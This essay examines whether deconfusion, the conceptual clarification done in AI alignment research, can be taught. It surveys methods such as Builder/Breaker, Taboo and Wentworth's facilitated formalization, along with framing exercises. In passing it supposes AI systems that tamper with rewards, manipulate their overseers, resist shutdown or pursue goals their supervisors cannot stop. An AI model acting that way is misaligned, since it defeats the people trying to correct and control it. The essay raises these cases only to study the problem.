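# Deconfusion as a Trainable Skill in Conceptual Alignment Research

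## What deconfusion means and what teaching it would require

Deconfusion is research that produces a clearer way of thinking about a subject, rather than a new fact about it or a new tool. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Deconfusion is still mainly associated with conceptual alignment research, the study of what the alignment problem is and which concepts describe it. People do this research mainly through argument, definition and mathematics rather than experiment. A few researchers seem to be unusually good at deconfusion, but it is much less clear whether they could teach a junior researcher to do it as well.

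In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022), Rice and Manheim describe AI alignment as the problem of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable AI systems so that they produce all and only the outcomes their creators want. Developers adjust a very large program until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing out its goals by hand. The program can score well while pursuing something that was only correlated with the measure during training, much as evolution selected for offspring and produced people who use birth control. This mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system more capable than its supervisors could pursue the wrong thing very effectively, and they might not be able to stop it.

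It is hard to state this problem without words like "goal", "pursue" and "optimize", and some researchers think nobody yet knows precisely what those words mean for a machine. In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares admitted that if someone pushed him to explain "optimization" or "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused. For example, nobody needs to worry that Deep Blue or AlphaGo, the programs that beat champions at chess and Go, will take over the world, however much computing power they get. Intuitively, this is because they reason about a board and not about the real world, but it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world requires. The system can't need to have a literal description of reality among the possibilities it considers, because ancient humans reasoned about the world without suspecting that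 equations describe it. Perhaps the system has to build small internal models that stand for the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full of spirits count as such a model and a chessboard doesn't. Soares had no answer, and suspected that the questions were confused.

Proponents of this kind of work compare the situation to building a Moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus. Rice and Manheim collect objections to the work, including one from the safety researcher Rohin Shah that an imprecise theory would be too many steps away from a working system to help much. Another is that people who study the safety of machine learning systems directly also clarify concepts as they go. The field has not settled the matter. The September 2026 version of LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page introduces the theory of goal-directed systems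 by noting that some people think alignment depends on resolving its "fundamental confusions", while others prefer more prosaic approaches.

### Infinity before and after Cantor

Several MIRI staff wrote the 2018 update, which appeared under Soares's name. It informally defines deconfusion as reaching the point where you can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

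Soares gives infinity as an example. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. Doing so turns 8 + ∞ = ∞ into 8 = 0. The child's arithmetic is correct, but it treats infinity as a very large number that obeys the rules for numbers. According to Soares, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, and more care would not have helped them because they were making the same assumption.

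In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor asked about collections instead, and treated two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with nothing left over. Suppose we add eight new objects to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number *n* with *n* + 8. Everything has a partner, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original, and 8 + ∞ = ∞ is true and no longer strange. The old reasoning fails at subtraction. Removing all the counting numbers from the counting numbers leaves nothing, removing only those above 8 leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. The collections removed are all the same infinite size, but the results differ. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no definite value, and the step to 8 = 0 was invalid.

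Soares says that at twenty he could think about infinity without falling into any of these confusions, even though he was a weaker mathematician than Cantor or the best mathematicians of 1700, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked to produce. He thinks discussion of AI risk has progressed in a similar way. By his account, serious people in 1998 argued without progress over whether intelligence was a coherent concept, and a fourteen-year-old can now skip most of that by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

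### Shimi's refinement

Soares's definition describes a condition a person can be in, and leaves open what anyone does to get there. In 2021 Adam Shimi, who had come to alignment from a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, proposed an account that starts from the activity. On his view, to deconfuse an idea is to break it down into ideas one already understands better, with some application in mind. The application can be anything, curiosity included. There has to be one, though, because it settles which version of an intuition is worth keeping. Someone who wants to know what an "agent" is in order to predict which AI systems will resist shutdown, and someone who wants to know in order to assign legal responsibility, may need different answers, and neither has to find the essence of agency. (Shimi also describes the kinds of conceptual tool this work produces, and how to check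 each kind.)

This kind of confusion is hard to notice in oneself. A person uses a word in one sense to make one point and in another sense to make the next, and feels at most a nagging unease. Someone who could say clearly what was wrong would already be less confused.

Ignorance is different from confusion. A student who hasn't read the thermodynamics textbook doesn't understand entropy, but can learn it by studying the book. Shimi doesn't count fixing ignorance as deconfusion, so he excludes most distillation, the work of rewriting known results so that newcomers can follow them. He would count the occasional rewrite that produces a better version of the idea. He also excludes ordinary problem solving. Proving that the real numbers outnumber the counting numbers is hard, but the question is already well posed once Cantor's pairing definition is in place.

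After talking to Soares, Shimi conceded that his account had not yet deconfused deconfusion, since it had not made anyone better at the work. He hoped it would eventually lead to something like a textbook.

### Passing on a clarification and passing on the skill

Soares says that people can pass on a finished clarification. He learned Cantor's idea through his education, but we don't expect a student who has learned some set theory to be able to do what Cantor did. In another of Soares's examples, Michael Faraday could convey his intuitions about electromagnetism only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and found a language that expressed those intuitions in three lines. Physics students now learn Maxwell's equations, but the equations don't show how he got them from the notes.

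Published work in alignment has the same defect. Soares apologizes that his own academic papers do a poor job of telling the reader what he had been confused about before. A clarified idea usually sounds obviously true once stated, and a learner who reads these papers sees the answer but has to guess what was difficult.

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) gives an early, pessimistic view of whether the ability to produce new clarifications can be passed on. The piece, to which Soares refers readers for more on deconfusion, describes a closely related skill called "disentanglement research", which means untangling questions in an area that does not yet have settled concepts or methods. Flynn, who recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute at the time, had tried the work and, by his own account, failed at it. He thought it took a particular aptitude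 that was rare and not strongly tied to other talents. He found good work easy to recognize once finished, but he had no idea how people did it, and the only predictor of success he knew was past success. MIRI took a similar approach to hiring. Until it changed direction in 2018, it required an extremely close fit in research taste, and Soares says many of the staff already had that taste when they arrived.

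This is evidence about selecting people for the skill. A recruiter who can't say what makes people good at something can't rule out that it can be taught. Flynn has also since marked the essay as no longer endorsed. He advised people who were unsure to pick a sticky question, try to disentangle it and see how it went. That tests whether someone already has the ability, but it provides little evidence about whether they could acquire it.

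Deconfusion is a trainable skill only if training makes people better at it, the improvement lasts, and it carries over to problems they have not seen before.

Anyone running a mentoring programme will find it hard to show that the programme caused a mentee's improvement. Researchers who study cognitive training compare their trainees with an active control group, people who spend the same time on some other engaging task. *Up, down, and all around* (2025) points out that without such a group, nobody can tell the effect of the training from the effect of practice on the test. Mentees might also improve for other reasons, since someone who spends three months among alignment researchers reads a great deal, hears the vocabulary every day, and was probably promising to begin with.

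A test straight after training may catch only a temporary change, so researchers in physiotherapy and medical education routinely test again hours or days later, as *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* explains. Feedback can also make learners look more skilled than they are. *Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles*, on teaching workers to lift safely, describes learners who do well while the feedback continues and get worse when it stops, because they have been relying on the feedback instead of attending to the task. Similarly, a mentee learning deconfusion might ask excellent questions by watching for the mentor's frowns, and ask worse ones when the mentor is absent.

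The requirement about new problems is a requirement for what psychologists call transfer, which means applying something learned on one kind of problem to another kind. This is unrelated to Soares's passing of ideas between people. *Cognitive Training* calls it near transfer when the two domains are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer when they are only loosely related, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. Getting better at clarifying "goal" after practice on "optimizer" would be near transfer. Getting better at it after a course in everyday reasoning would be much farther transfer.

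Deconfusion training should mainly produce transfer to new concepts, since learners need only remember a concept that the course has already clarified. Transfer is less essential for many other skills. A surgeon who can do only one operation, for example, is still useful. The need for transfer also makes the results of deconfusion training hard to mark. Experiments can confirm a scientific theory's predictions and a proof can establish a theorem, but Alex Altair argues in *Agent foundations* (2025) that conceptual work on agents fits neither model well.

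### Whether "confused" is the right word

There may also be less confusion to dissolve than MIRI supposes. Cole Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026) takes its title from a phrase common among researchers around MIRI, who usually offer it as a reason to delay building advanced AI until certain mathematics exists. Wyeth, who works in agent foundations himself, suspects that people use the phrase partly to signal membership in the group, and he thinks there is about a 65% chance that it wrongly describes what people know.

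Wyeth objects that "confused" implies more than "ignorant" or "uncertain". It suggests that we lack the concepts even to begin, and he thinks we have most of them. Statistics, economics, game theory, decision theory and learning theory all include formal accounts of agents, and they share tools such as probability. Very few people know enough of these fields to see how they connect, but that is a lack of scholarship rather than of concepts. Wyeth compares agency to life, which has some general principles (evolution, thermodynamic limits), a good deal of common machinery such as DNA, and a great variety of other mechanisms, some more puzzling than others. He is confused about narrower questions, namely what it would mean for a learning system to keep its knowledge in a form that people could read, and what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it, which alignment researchers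 call corrigibility.

If he is right, training should look much like graduate school. Mentees would spend most of their time studying decision theory and learning theory properly. The part of deconfusion left to teach would be how to isolate one small confusion that matters for safety, a skill he thinks experienced researchers in the area mostly already have.

In the replies to the post, one commenter says Wyeth has misread the slogan. The commenter argues that there is already a paradigm, expected utility maximization, which models an agent as choosing the action with the best probability-weighted average outcome. On this reading, the slogan means that the paradigm's anomalies point to a better one. The commenter compares this to physics before Einstein. Physicists could truthfully have said they were confused about space and time, even though they had plenty of equations that used both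 and predicted well, and telling them to work only on the confusions with practical bearing would have been bad advice. Wyeth answers that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but he sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory for agents with limited computing power. He also thinks AI safety is more like landing on the Moon than discovering relativity. One reply says that, in that case, the field has got about as far as the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns.

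A commenter who used to work on alignment criticizes the comparison with biology. There was a large literature on living things before Darwin too, and even a biologist in 1900 knew nothing of gene regulatory networks, the systems through which genes switch one another on and off, and had no way to notice that this knowledge was missing. The commenter had searched several fields for ideas about minds and found little. The commenter also thinks narrowing the question wouldn't help, because a mind that can rewrite itself may discard the feature you chose to study, and you can't know which features will stay without understanding minds fairly generally. Wyeth thinks it is a strategic mistake to ask what a mind is when you want to know what trust is. But he grants that we lack the concepts needed for alignment, and would happily say "we are confused about AI alignment".

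The historical argument is sound, but it applies to every science at every point in its history, so it can't show that the theory of agency is in an especially bad state. Wyeth's optimism is no better supported. He says it rests partly on intuitions from computer science and partly on finding, as he studied more, that existing work did better than he had expected.

The critics' view changes the teaching exercises more than the syllabus, since nobody can look for anomalies in expected utility theory without knowing it thoroughly. Mentees would also need to practice noticing where the theory gives a silly answer or none, and building concepts that no field supplies. The former alignment researcher recommends working things out for oneself even where reading would be quicker, but agrees with Wyeth that people in this community are too dismissive of academia. On Wyeth's view, it makes sense for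 a mentor to set a question that economics or learning theory has already answered, withhold the answer, and compare it with the mentee's. His critics could use the same exercise as a warm-up, but for the questions they care most about, the mentor has no answer to compare against.

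## The steps from a vague worry to a workable question

Telling a mentee to become less confused doesn't help much, so a mentor needs smaller steps for the mentee to practice. Several researchers have described how they do parts of this work. Their accounts overlap and each leaves gaps, but together they cover most of the steps from deciding which word needs clarifying to stating a mathematical conjecture about it.

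### Finding the word that causes the trouble

The worry that an advanced AI might not do what people want contains several unclear words, and a researcher has to decide which to work on. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) describes a game that helps with this. One player, Builder, proposes a plan for avoiding disaster and states its assumptions. The other, Breaker, looks for a plausible situation in which an assumption is false or the plan fails even though all the assumptions hold. Builder then repairs the plan or abandons it.

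Suppose Builder proposes to train a system by rewarding good behaviour. Breaker replies that the rewards fit two lessons equally well, "behave well" and "do whatever makes the reward high", and that a system that learned the second might tamper with its rewards or manipulate the people who give them. Breaker doesn't have to believe this will happen. Demski says readers of alignment research often mistake such counterexamples for confident predictions, when they show only that the rewards don't rule out the bad case. Builder might answer that the system will come to value good behaviour for its own sake. If the argument keeps returning to what "value" means, that word is worth clarifying.

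The game turns a rough plan into either a better plan or a short list of terms that need defining before the plan can progress. Demski thinks this is how "optimization", "agent" and "beliefs" became important. As an exercise, he suggests playing the game on the whole alignment problem until you have a vague but plausible plan, then asking which terms you would have to define before anyone could judge it. You then try to define them and check whether the definitions contain further terms that you can't explain.

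Demski treats the game as cooperative. Both players want to know which plans could work, and each guards against a different kind of mistake. A good Breaker therefore looks for a counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If Breaker can find only fiddly technical objections, the informal idea has survived and the players can start to make it precise.

One commenter objects that the game leads people to treat every speculative danger as a certainty and to keep complicating their plans until they are considering contorted ones. The commenter thinks that a system trained first on human data and then rewarded for approaching diamonds might come to want diamonds, and that experiments could show under what conditions this happens. A player who hears "what if it learns to model its feedback?" may give up on the simple method before anyone has tested it. Demski answers that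 Builder is free to make that argument, and that players should return to abandoned plans when the alternatives look worse. He suspects the fault is in how he plays rather than in the game. He may be right, but a beginner is likely to play the same way, because the rules don't help players tell a serious counterexample from a merely possible one.

### Looking for two intuitions that conflict

Once the researcher has a word, they need to find out what is confusing about it. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses how Soares did this with a small team he mentored that included Kwa. As Kwa describes the method, the researcher takes an intuition that something is possible and an intuition that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until they can see how the two fit together or which one to reject.

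Kwa heard from another researcher, Lawrence Chan, that people at CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, had worked in a similar way on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. According to some theorems, behaviour alone can't settle this. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to lose, or may want to win and play badly. Yet people make good guesses about what others want by watching them. If both are true, the observers must be assuming something about people that the theorems leave out, and a researcher can try to find out what. Kwa says the CHAI researchers moved on fairly quickly from this stage to ordinary theory and experiments. He also thinks inverse reinforcement learning proved unproductive, so the example supports the method only as a way of finding questions.

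Kwa tentatively fits the history of decision theory to the same pattern. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that holds a small prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Whatever the closed box holds, you get more by taking both, but the people who take only the closed box leave richer. On his reading, the conflict eased when some theorists decided that doing well mattered more to them than following principles that had seemed rational.

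Jeremy Gillen, another member of the team, gives the most detailed account of working through the cases. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He began with an agent whose beliefs formed a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The agent could replace one part of the diagram with something more detailed, at least sometimes without changing the part its goal referred to. A teammate noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix that, the agent had to represent its own future planning, which caused new difficulties, and fixing those caused more. Gillen never solved all of them, but he came to see why earlier researchers had worked on agents that reason about themselves. He says that problems usually felt small and fixable until he had a version tiny enough to work through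 on paper, and that producing this version was the hardest part for him.

Kwa got stuck at an earlier step because he never learned to come up with the conflicting pair of intuitions. When teammates shared theirs, the pairs struck him as either dumb or inscrutable. The pair also has to be open to rigorous analysis, and he doesn't know how to find such pairs reliably. He allows that "two intuitions in tension" may be too narrow a description of what a researcher needs at this point. He felt he had become more competent at the later step of examining intuitions, which he thinks is mostly normal research, so standard guides such as George Pólya's book on problem solving should help with it.

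### Taking the word away

Some disagreements disappear when people stop using a word. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, borrows a rule from the party game Taboo, in which players must convey a word without saying it. Two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. If neither may say "sound", one says the tree produces acoustic vibrations, the other says it produces no auditory experiences, and they turn out to agree. If "acoustic vibrations" also causes confusion, they can replace it with pressure waves in a material, and then with the wave equation.

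Taboo can also uncover a disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that if you asked a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another. If they couldn't use words like "computer" or "think" to describe what they expected to see, they might find that they expected quite different things. In both cases, Taboo replaces a disputed word with a description of what someone would observe or of how something works inside.

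The operation obviously fails when people swap the word for a synonym or coin a new one. It can also fail when the replacement leaves out part of the original meaning. If "goal" is replaced with "the state a system usually ends up in", then a marble in a bowl has the goal of reaching the bottom. This is better taken as evidence that the replacement was poor than as evidence that talk of goals is empty. *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), an essay on clarifying many related concepts at once, gives a reason to be careful about discarding such concepts. An AI that plans is planning towards something, so a researcher who gives up the concept of wanting still has to explain what determines the direction. The researcher will probably bring back a worse version of the old concept under another name without noticing.

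Sometimes a question still feels open after people have agreed on all the facts. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Yudkowsky advises people to stop trying to answer such a question and ask what in the mind makes it feel like one. He uses the example of whether a tree makes a sound if it falls in a forest and no one hears it. He imagines a simple neural network with a central unit for the category "sound" and outer units for features such as vibrations and experiences. Even when every outer unit has a definite value, the central unit may still be unsettled, and he thinks we experience this as an unanswered question. He wants a step-by-step account of how the mind produces the puzzle, made of pieces that aren't themselves puzzling.

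He thinks people mostly fail at this by stopping too soon. You can prove that free will doesn't exist and still have no idea what goes on in a believer's head. You can also make up an evolutionary story in which believers in free will were more optimistic and had more children. That might explain why the belief spread, but not how a brain generates it.

Yudkowsky says you will know you have finished when you have no sense of a remaining question. But he admits that people can also feel finished when they aren't. A mentee can therefore treat a lingering doubt as a reason to continue, but not its absence as a reason to stop.

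### Could Asher have swerved?

Yudkowsky assigned free will to his readers as homework, and Soares's team worked through it too. In the team's version, Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve off it. Asher felt able to swerve. But if the universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws settle everything that happens, then Asher could not have swerved. This looked to Kwa like a confusion about the definition of "could" rather than an exciting conflict.

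Tabooing the word seems to support him. We can replace one use with "Asher felt able to swerve" and the other with "if the universe ran forward again from the same start, Asher would swerve". The first sentence is true and the second is false, which leaves nothing to argue about.

Yudkowsky's own answer, in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), starts with a simple planning program. From the present situation, the program works out where each available action would lead, repeats this for each new situation, and labels every situation it finds as reachable. Someone who knows the roads from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley can likewise work out, without driving anywhere, that Berkeley is reachable. The program must treat all its basic actions as available before it chooses, or it would have nothing to compare. Yudkowsky thinks that "I could do it" is how this label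 feels from the inside. On this view, Asher could have swerved in the sense that he would have swerved if he had chosen to, even if it was physically impossible for him to make that choice.

Unlike "the word is ambiguous," this answer turns the old puzzle into a question that a mathematician can work on. A planner has to work out the consequences of actions it isn't going to take. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a MIRI paper, makes this a technical question. If a deterministic program in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, what "would happen" if it selected a different one? Running the program again doesn't help, because it will select the same action. Anyone who wants to define precisely what it means for such a program to decide well needs an answer.

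Kwa took a similar view in a follow-up comment. He wrote that if you define two senses of "could", declare each side right in its own sense and stop there, you lose the intuitions and the path to further insight. Both intuitions have to stay in mind long enough for you to lay out what each assumes. He added that the hardest part for him had been having the intuitions at all.

The exercise has limits even for someone who does feel the conflict. Nobody can establish by reflection alone that the universe is deterministic, so one could also resolve the conflict by denying determinism. Yudkowsky's account also assumes that a planning process feels like something from the inside, and many philosophers would consider explaining that the harder problem. Neither point matters much to someone who only wants to build a decision procedure.

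### What the work should produce

Deconfusion should produce something other people can use, and Adam Shimi's *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021) distinguishes three sorts of product. He calls the main one a handle, the finished explanation of the confusing idea. It can be a formal definition, such as Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking, but sometimes a list of examples or a story is enough. Shimi's example of a story is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes ways that alignment might go wrong. You check a handle by asking whether it fits your original intuitions and whether it helps with the application. Shimi remarks that anybody with a little practice can produce a formal definition, but it is much harder to argue that the definition captures the idea and that no rival definition would satisfy the same argument.

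A researcher who keeps needing the same missing concepts has to build a language, a set of terms in which to express handles. Shimi counts *Risks from Learned Optimization* as such a language because it divided the alignment problem into parts and named them. The terms succeed only if they let the researcher build the handles that were missing, however tidy they are.

A translation connects the confusing subject to a field that already has clear concepts. For example, Claude Shannon's master's thesis linked electronic circuits to Boolean logic. Shimi knew of no example from alignment. A successful translation saves a great deal of work, but if the match is only a loose analogy, the other field's results may not carry over.

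Shimi compares this process to writing a computer function that you don't yet know how to write, and the comparison could help a mentor see what a mentee needs. A programmer who knows what the function should do in many cases, but can only write a separate rule for each, needs to find what the cases have in common. One who knows what it should do in hardly any cases should collect more of them before attempting a definition.

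### Planning a party

John Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022) gives the most explicit procedure for turning an intuition into a mathematical conjecture. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried it that summer with participants in MATS, a mentored research programme for newcomers to the field. People work in pairs, where one person has the intuition and the other, the facilitator, helps them express it.

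At a minimum, the facilitator can just listen, like the rubber duck that programmers explain their bugs to. A skilled facilitator also asks for examples, summarizes what they have understood and restates the argument, so that both people understand the idea the same way. The facilitator doesn't propose solutions, point out ways the idea might fail or contribute ideas because, according to Wentworth, a vague idea is brittle and a well-meant suggestion can replace it with a different one.

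His example begins with a host who wants to get ten people into one room on a particular night, when they could all be doing different things. If each guest had a hundred ways to spend the evening, there would be 100¹⁰ combinations, or a hundred billion billion, and the host would be aiming for one of them. The facilitator then asks for a physical example whenever the host says anything abstract, so the host would have to replace "coordinate everybody" with something like "send ten calendar invitations."

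The host then claims that the actions in the story have to "point in the same direction". All ten invitations need to give the same time and place, and these have to match what the host wants. If half of them give a different time or place, the party fails. The facilitator keeps asking what each phrase corresponds to physically, and here "direction" corresponds to the time and place on the invitation.

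The next version doesn't mention parties. To steer part of the world into a small set of its possible states, a system needs its actions to point consistently in the same direction. The facilitator has the host repeat this slowly several times. Whenever something important comes up, they name it and ask for its type signature, a statement of what kind of thing it is, such as what it takes as input and gives as output. This question is useful for "direction", which could be a way of scoring outcomes, since any action can do well or badly on such a score. It can no longer be a time and place, because the system may be steering something other than a party.

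Wentworth's formal version uses a score of this sort. Let *X* be the final state of the world, and let *P′* be a probability distribution over the states in which the party succeeds. Then log *P′*[*X*] is high if *X* is a typical successful party and low if it isn't. The conjecture is that many of the host's actions must select outcomes in some top percentile of the expected value, E[log *P′*[*X*]]. The facilitator now asks what can vary in the story and in the formula. The pair may be able to state a more general claim if the formula fixes something that can vary in the story. If something fixed in the story can vary in the formula, the formula is missing a condition. If anything is still vague, they go back to the story.

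The last step is to "wiggle" the example. Wentworth takes the idea from school geometry, where students picture a diagram moving to see which parts of it can change. The host keeps a typical party in mind, varies whatever the formula allows, and checks whether the result still makes sense. Wentworth doesn't carry out this step for the party, but doing so reveals two problems.

Suppose the host would be equally happy with a party at seven or at eight, so that *P′* covers both. While the other nine invitations are unwritten, an invitation for seven scores exactly as well as one for eight. Both can be in the top percentile, so the host can send five of each, which in the story ruins the party. All ten invitations need to give the same time, but a formula that scores them one at a time doesn't require this. The host could either score all ten jointly or first settle on seven o'clock and narrow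 *P′* to that party, so that any invitations that match the plan also match one another. "Pointing in the same direction" is a relation among the actions in the first repair, and a relation between each action and an already chosen target in the second. The phrase had covered both meanings, and nobody needed to distinguish them while the host had only one party in mind.

The other problem is that a guest might fall ill, so every action leaves at least a tiny chance that the party fails. If *P′* gives every failed party a probability of zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity. Every action then has an expected score of minus infinity, and they all tie. Since real hosts accept small risks, *P′* has to give failures a small positive probability.

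A facilitator may ask what else about the party could change, but Wentworth's rule forbids supplying the answer, even if the facilitator notices the clash between seven and eight. Wentworth finds that practically everyone who tries the role asks for examples too rarely, and he tells people to aim to be annoying. He also says the steps probably aren't near optimal yet.

### Formalizing too early

A host who stopped at the first formula could have proved theorems about it without finding out that it permits a ruined party. Shimi describes this temptation in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021). When one of his informal arguments collapsed, he missed the reliable proofs of his doctoral work. He would rush to write down a definition and study that, and it was then easy to forget to check whether the definition fitted the idea. He did this with goal-directedness, the property of acting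 in pursuit of a goal, and Wentworth pointed out the mistake. Shimi had also written a post arguing that he didn't need to look at applications, but later decided that he did.

*A hermeneutic net for agency* uses an invented dialogue about making an AI honest to show what can get lost when a worry is turned into a workable question. Honesty is attractive because we imagine the AI reporting from the same viewpoint it plans from, so that an honest report would reveal whatever it was trying to do. One character turns this idea into a project to train a separate program to read facts out of the AI, such as the location of the cheese in a maze. This is a good problem because people can check where the cheese is. But the training covers only things that people know how to check, and the separate program doesn't share the AI's viewpoint, which was the reason for hoping that honesty would help. The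 researcher can make steady progress on this problem without noticing that it is no longer the original one.

Shimi relays several precautions. You can assume that your definition is wrong and look for where it fails. He tested a later definition of goal-directedness this way, searching for cases where it barely separated a goal from its opposite. You can also build several toy models that contradict one another, which makes it harder to become attached to any of them. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, refuses to formalize his ideas early and keeps them vague until they settle into their final shape. Wentworth prefers to formalize a concept for one application at a time and unify the results later. A commenter on the post thinks this usually takes at least three applications, as different from one another as possible. Garrabrant's and Wentworth's approaches conflict, and Shimi doesn't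 say when to follow which.

He also warns against judging the result by a mathematician's standards. Most of the formal deconfusion he admires uses fairly basic tools, such as graphs and probability distributions, and he thinks an elegant model that loses a crucial detail is worse than a messy one that keeps it. He gives the opposite advice to people trained in philosophy or social science, encouraging them to build more mathematical models because they are already suspicious enough of formalization. A mentor would have to find out which way a mentee tends to err before passing on either piece of advice.

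### What a learner could follow from instructions

The rules of Builder/Breaker would fit on a page, and so would Wentworth's steps with the facilitator's questions. Taboo is simpler still. *Taboo Wall* gives instructions for a group version, in which the organizer writes up a growing list of banned words during an open discussion. Beginners can follow all of these methods without knowing the subject well. For example, a facilitator who has never thought about agency can still ask what a "direction" is physically.

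The instructions mostly supply questions, however, and someone has to judge the answers. A mentee who has replaced "goal" with a description must decide whether it leaves out anything important. Builder must decide whether a counterexample is fatal. The partner's role also differs between the procedures, since Breaker attacks the idea and a facilitator is not allowed to. It seems sensible to protect an idea while its owner is still trying to say it and to attack it afterwards, but someone has to notice when to switch.

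People can turn some of this judgement into tasks. A beginner will find it hard to say whether a definition feels right, but can at least try to find a case where it barely separates a goal from its opposite. Comparing degrees of freedom also gives a mentee a specific place to look for a mismatch.

Finding a productive pair of intuitions is the step with the least guidance. Kwa spent a year on the project and still didn't know how Soares did it. The free will exercise can't teach it, because the learner is given both intuitions at the start. To practice it, a mentee would have to start with only a topic, propose several pairs of conflicting intuitions, and hear from the mentor which were worth pursuing. The mentor would be relying on the same judgement the mentee was trying to learn.

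## Framing exercises and practice in generating examples

A mentee will find it hard to judge a definition of "agent", because nobody can supply the right answer. Practicing first on ideas that are already clear may help, since mistakes are easier to spot. John Wentworth's *Framing Practicum* is a series of short online exercises, each about one such idea from mathematics. He says that much of the value he gets from mathematics comes from its frames rather than from detailed calculation. A frame is a way of seeing a situation that suggests which questions to ask and what to ignore.

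Each exercise explains a frame, describes how to recognize it and lists the questions it suggests. The reader then has to come up with three examples that don't resemble any they have seen. As a bonus exercise, the reader considers what the frame suggests about each example. Wentworth allows 15 to 30 minutes for everything. The examples don't have to be useful or even correct, but readers post them in public, and he asks commenters to build on promising ideas and leave the weak ones alone.

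### A marble in a bowl

The exercise on stable equilibrium starts with a marble in a round bowl. If you poke the marble, it rolls around and settles at the bottom again. Someone who only cares where the marble ends up can ignore small pokes. They should pay attention to anything that moves the resting point, such as tipping the bowl, and to any push hard enough to send the marble over the rim.

One participant suggested the number of houses on fire in a city as an example of a stable equilibrium. It is normally close to zero, and when it rises, firefighters bring it back down. The bonus exercise would be to find something that could change the usual number. Closing half the fire stations might, but a single kitchen fire couldn't. The participant added that a very large fire also eventually burns itself out. The number of burning houses then returns to zero even though the city isn't restored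 to its earlier state, so whether this is a stable equilibrium depends on what we chose to count.

The same participant's next example, the weight of a heavy rock, only partly works. If you cake the rock in mud, the mud falls off and the weight returns to normal, but if you break a piece off, the rock stays lighter. The participant noticed this and suggested the weight of a car instead, since its owner replaces worn parts and burnt fuel. The rock shows that a system at a stable equilibrium has to recover from disturbances in both directions. This is easy to overlook with the marble, because the bowl slopes up on every side.

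Participants disagreed about whether a planet's orbit is stable. One counted it as stable because a small push leaves the planet circling the Sun. Another listed orbits and then withdrew the example, because the push changes the path permanently. Both are right about the physics, since the planet stays in orbit but on a slightly different ellipse. Similarly, a marble pushed on a flat tray can stay on the tray without going back to where it was. Staying within limits is a different property from returning to the same state, although the marble in the bowl has both.

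Another participant found the exercise much easier after realizing they could choose what to include in the system. If the system excludes cooking and digestion, lunch comes to rest with empty plates and full stomachs. Someone who runs a restaurant and has to keep food in stock would choose a different boundary, much as Shimi chooses how to deconfuse an idea based on the application.

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth gives two reasons for expecting such exercises to work. He thinks that people who know a mathematical idea often fail to use it because they don't notice that a new situation calls for it. Searching for unfamiliar examples should make those situations easier to recognize, and he hopes this will extend to problems that nobody yet knows how to frame. He also expects people to understand the idea better, because once they run out of obvious examples they have to consider borderline ones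 and so learn which parts of the idea are essential. The exercise gets harder with experience, as it should. One participant had to avoid physics and markets to feel that they were finding examples rather than remembering them.

The argument about recognition holds only if someone has already clarified the frame. Borderline cases matter more for deconfusion because they can also show that a frame is less clear than it looked.

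### When the examples don't fit the definition

This happened when a reader posting as AllAmericanBreakfast contributed a *Framing Practicum* exercise on semistable equilibrium, an idea from a textbook on differential equations. A semistable point attracts systems that start on one side and repels those that start on the other. A simple case is dx/dt = x², where *x* is position and dx/dt is velocity. The velocity is zero at *x* = 0 and positive everywhere else, so a system that starts at a negative value creeps up towards zero, and one that starts at a positive value moves away from it. The exercise illustrates this with a car race towards a cliff, in which drivers slow down near the edge but speed up if they go over.

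One participant gave the example of a meteor, which is slowed by the atmosphere and either burns up, which the participant treated as coming to rest, or reaches the ground. The participant admitted that this wasn't quite right, because nothing repels the meteors that get through. The meteor example has a threshold but no repulsion, whereas the cliff has both, so a reader who had seen only the cliff might not have noticed that these were separate requirements.

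Wentworth paid the author $40 for the examples and would have paid $10 more for a better name and a formal definition that fitted them more cleanly. He objected that true semistable points practically never occur, because the slightest change to the system destroys them. If the velocity is x² + 0.01, it is never zero, so there is no resting point. If it is x² − 0.01, there are two resting points, a stable one at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1. Another commenter's example, a neutron star, fits the second case. It is stable, but collapses into a black hole if something compresses it far enough.

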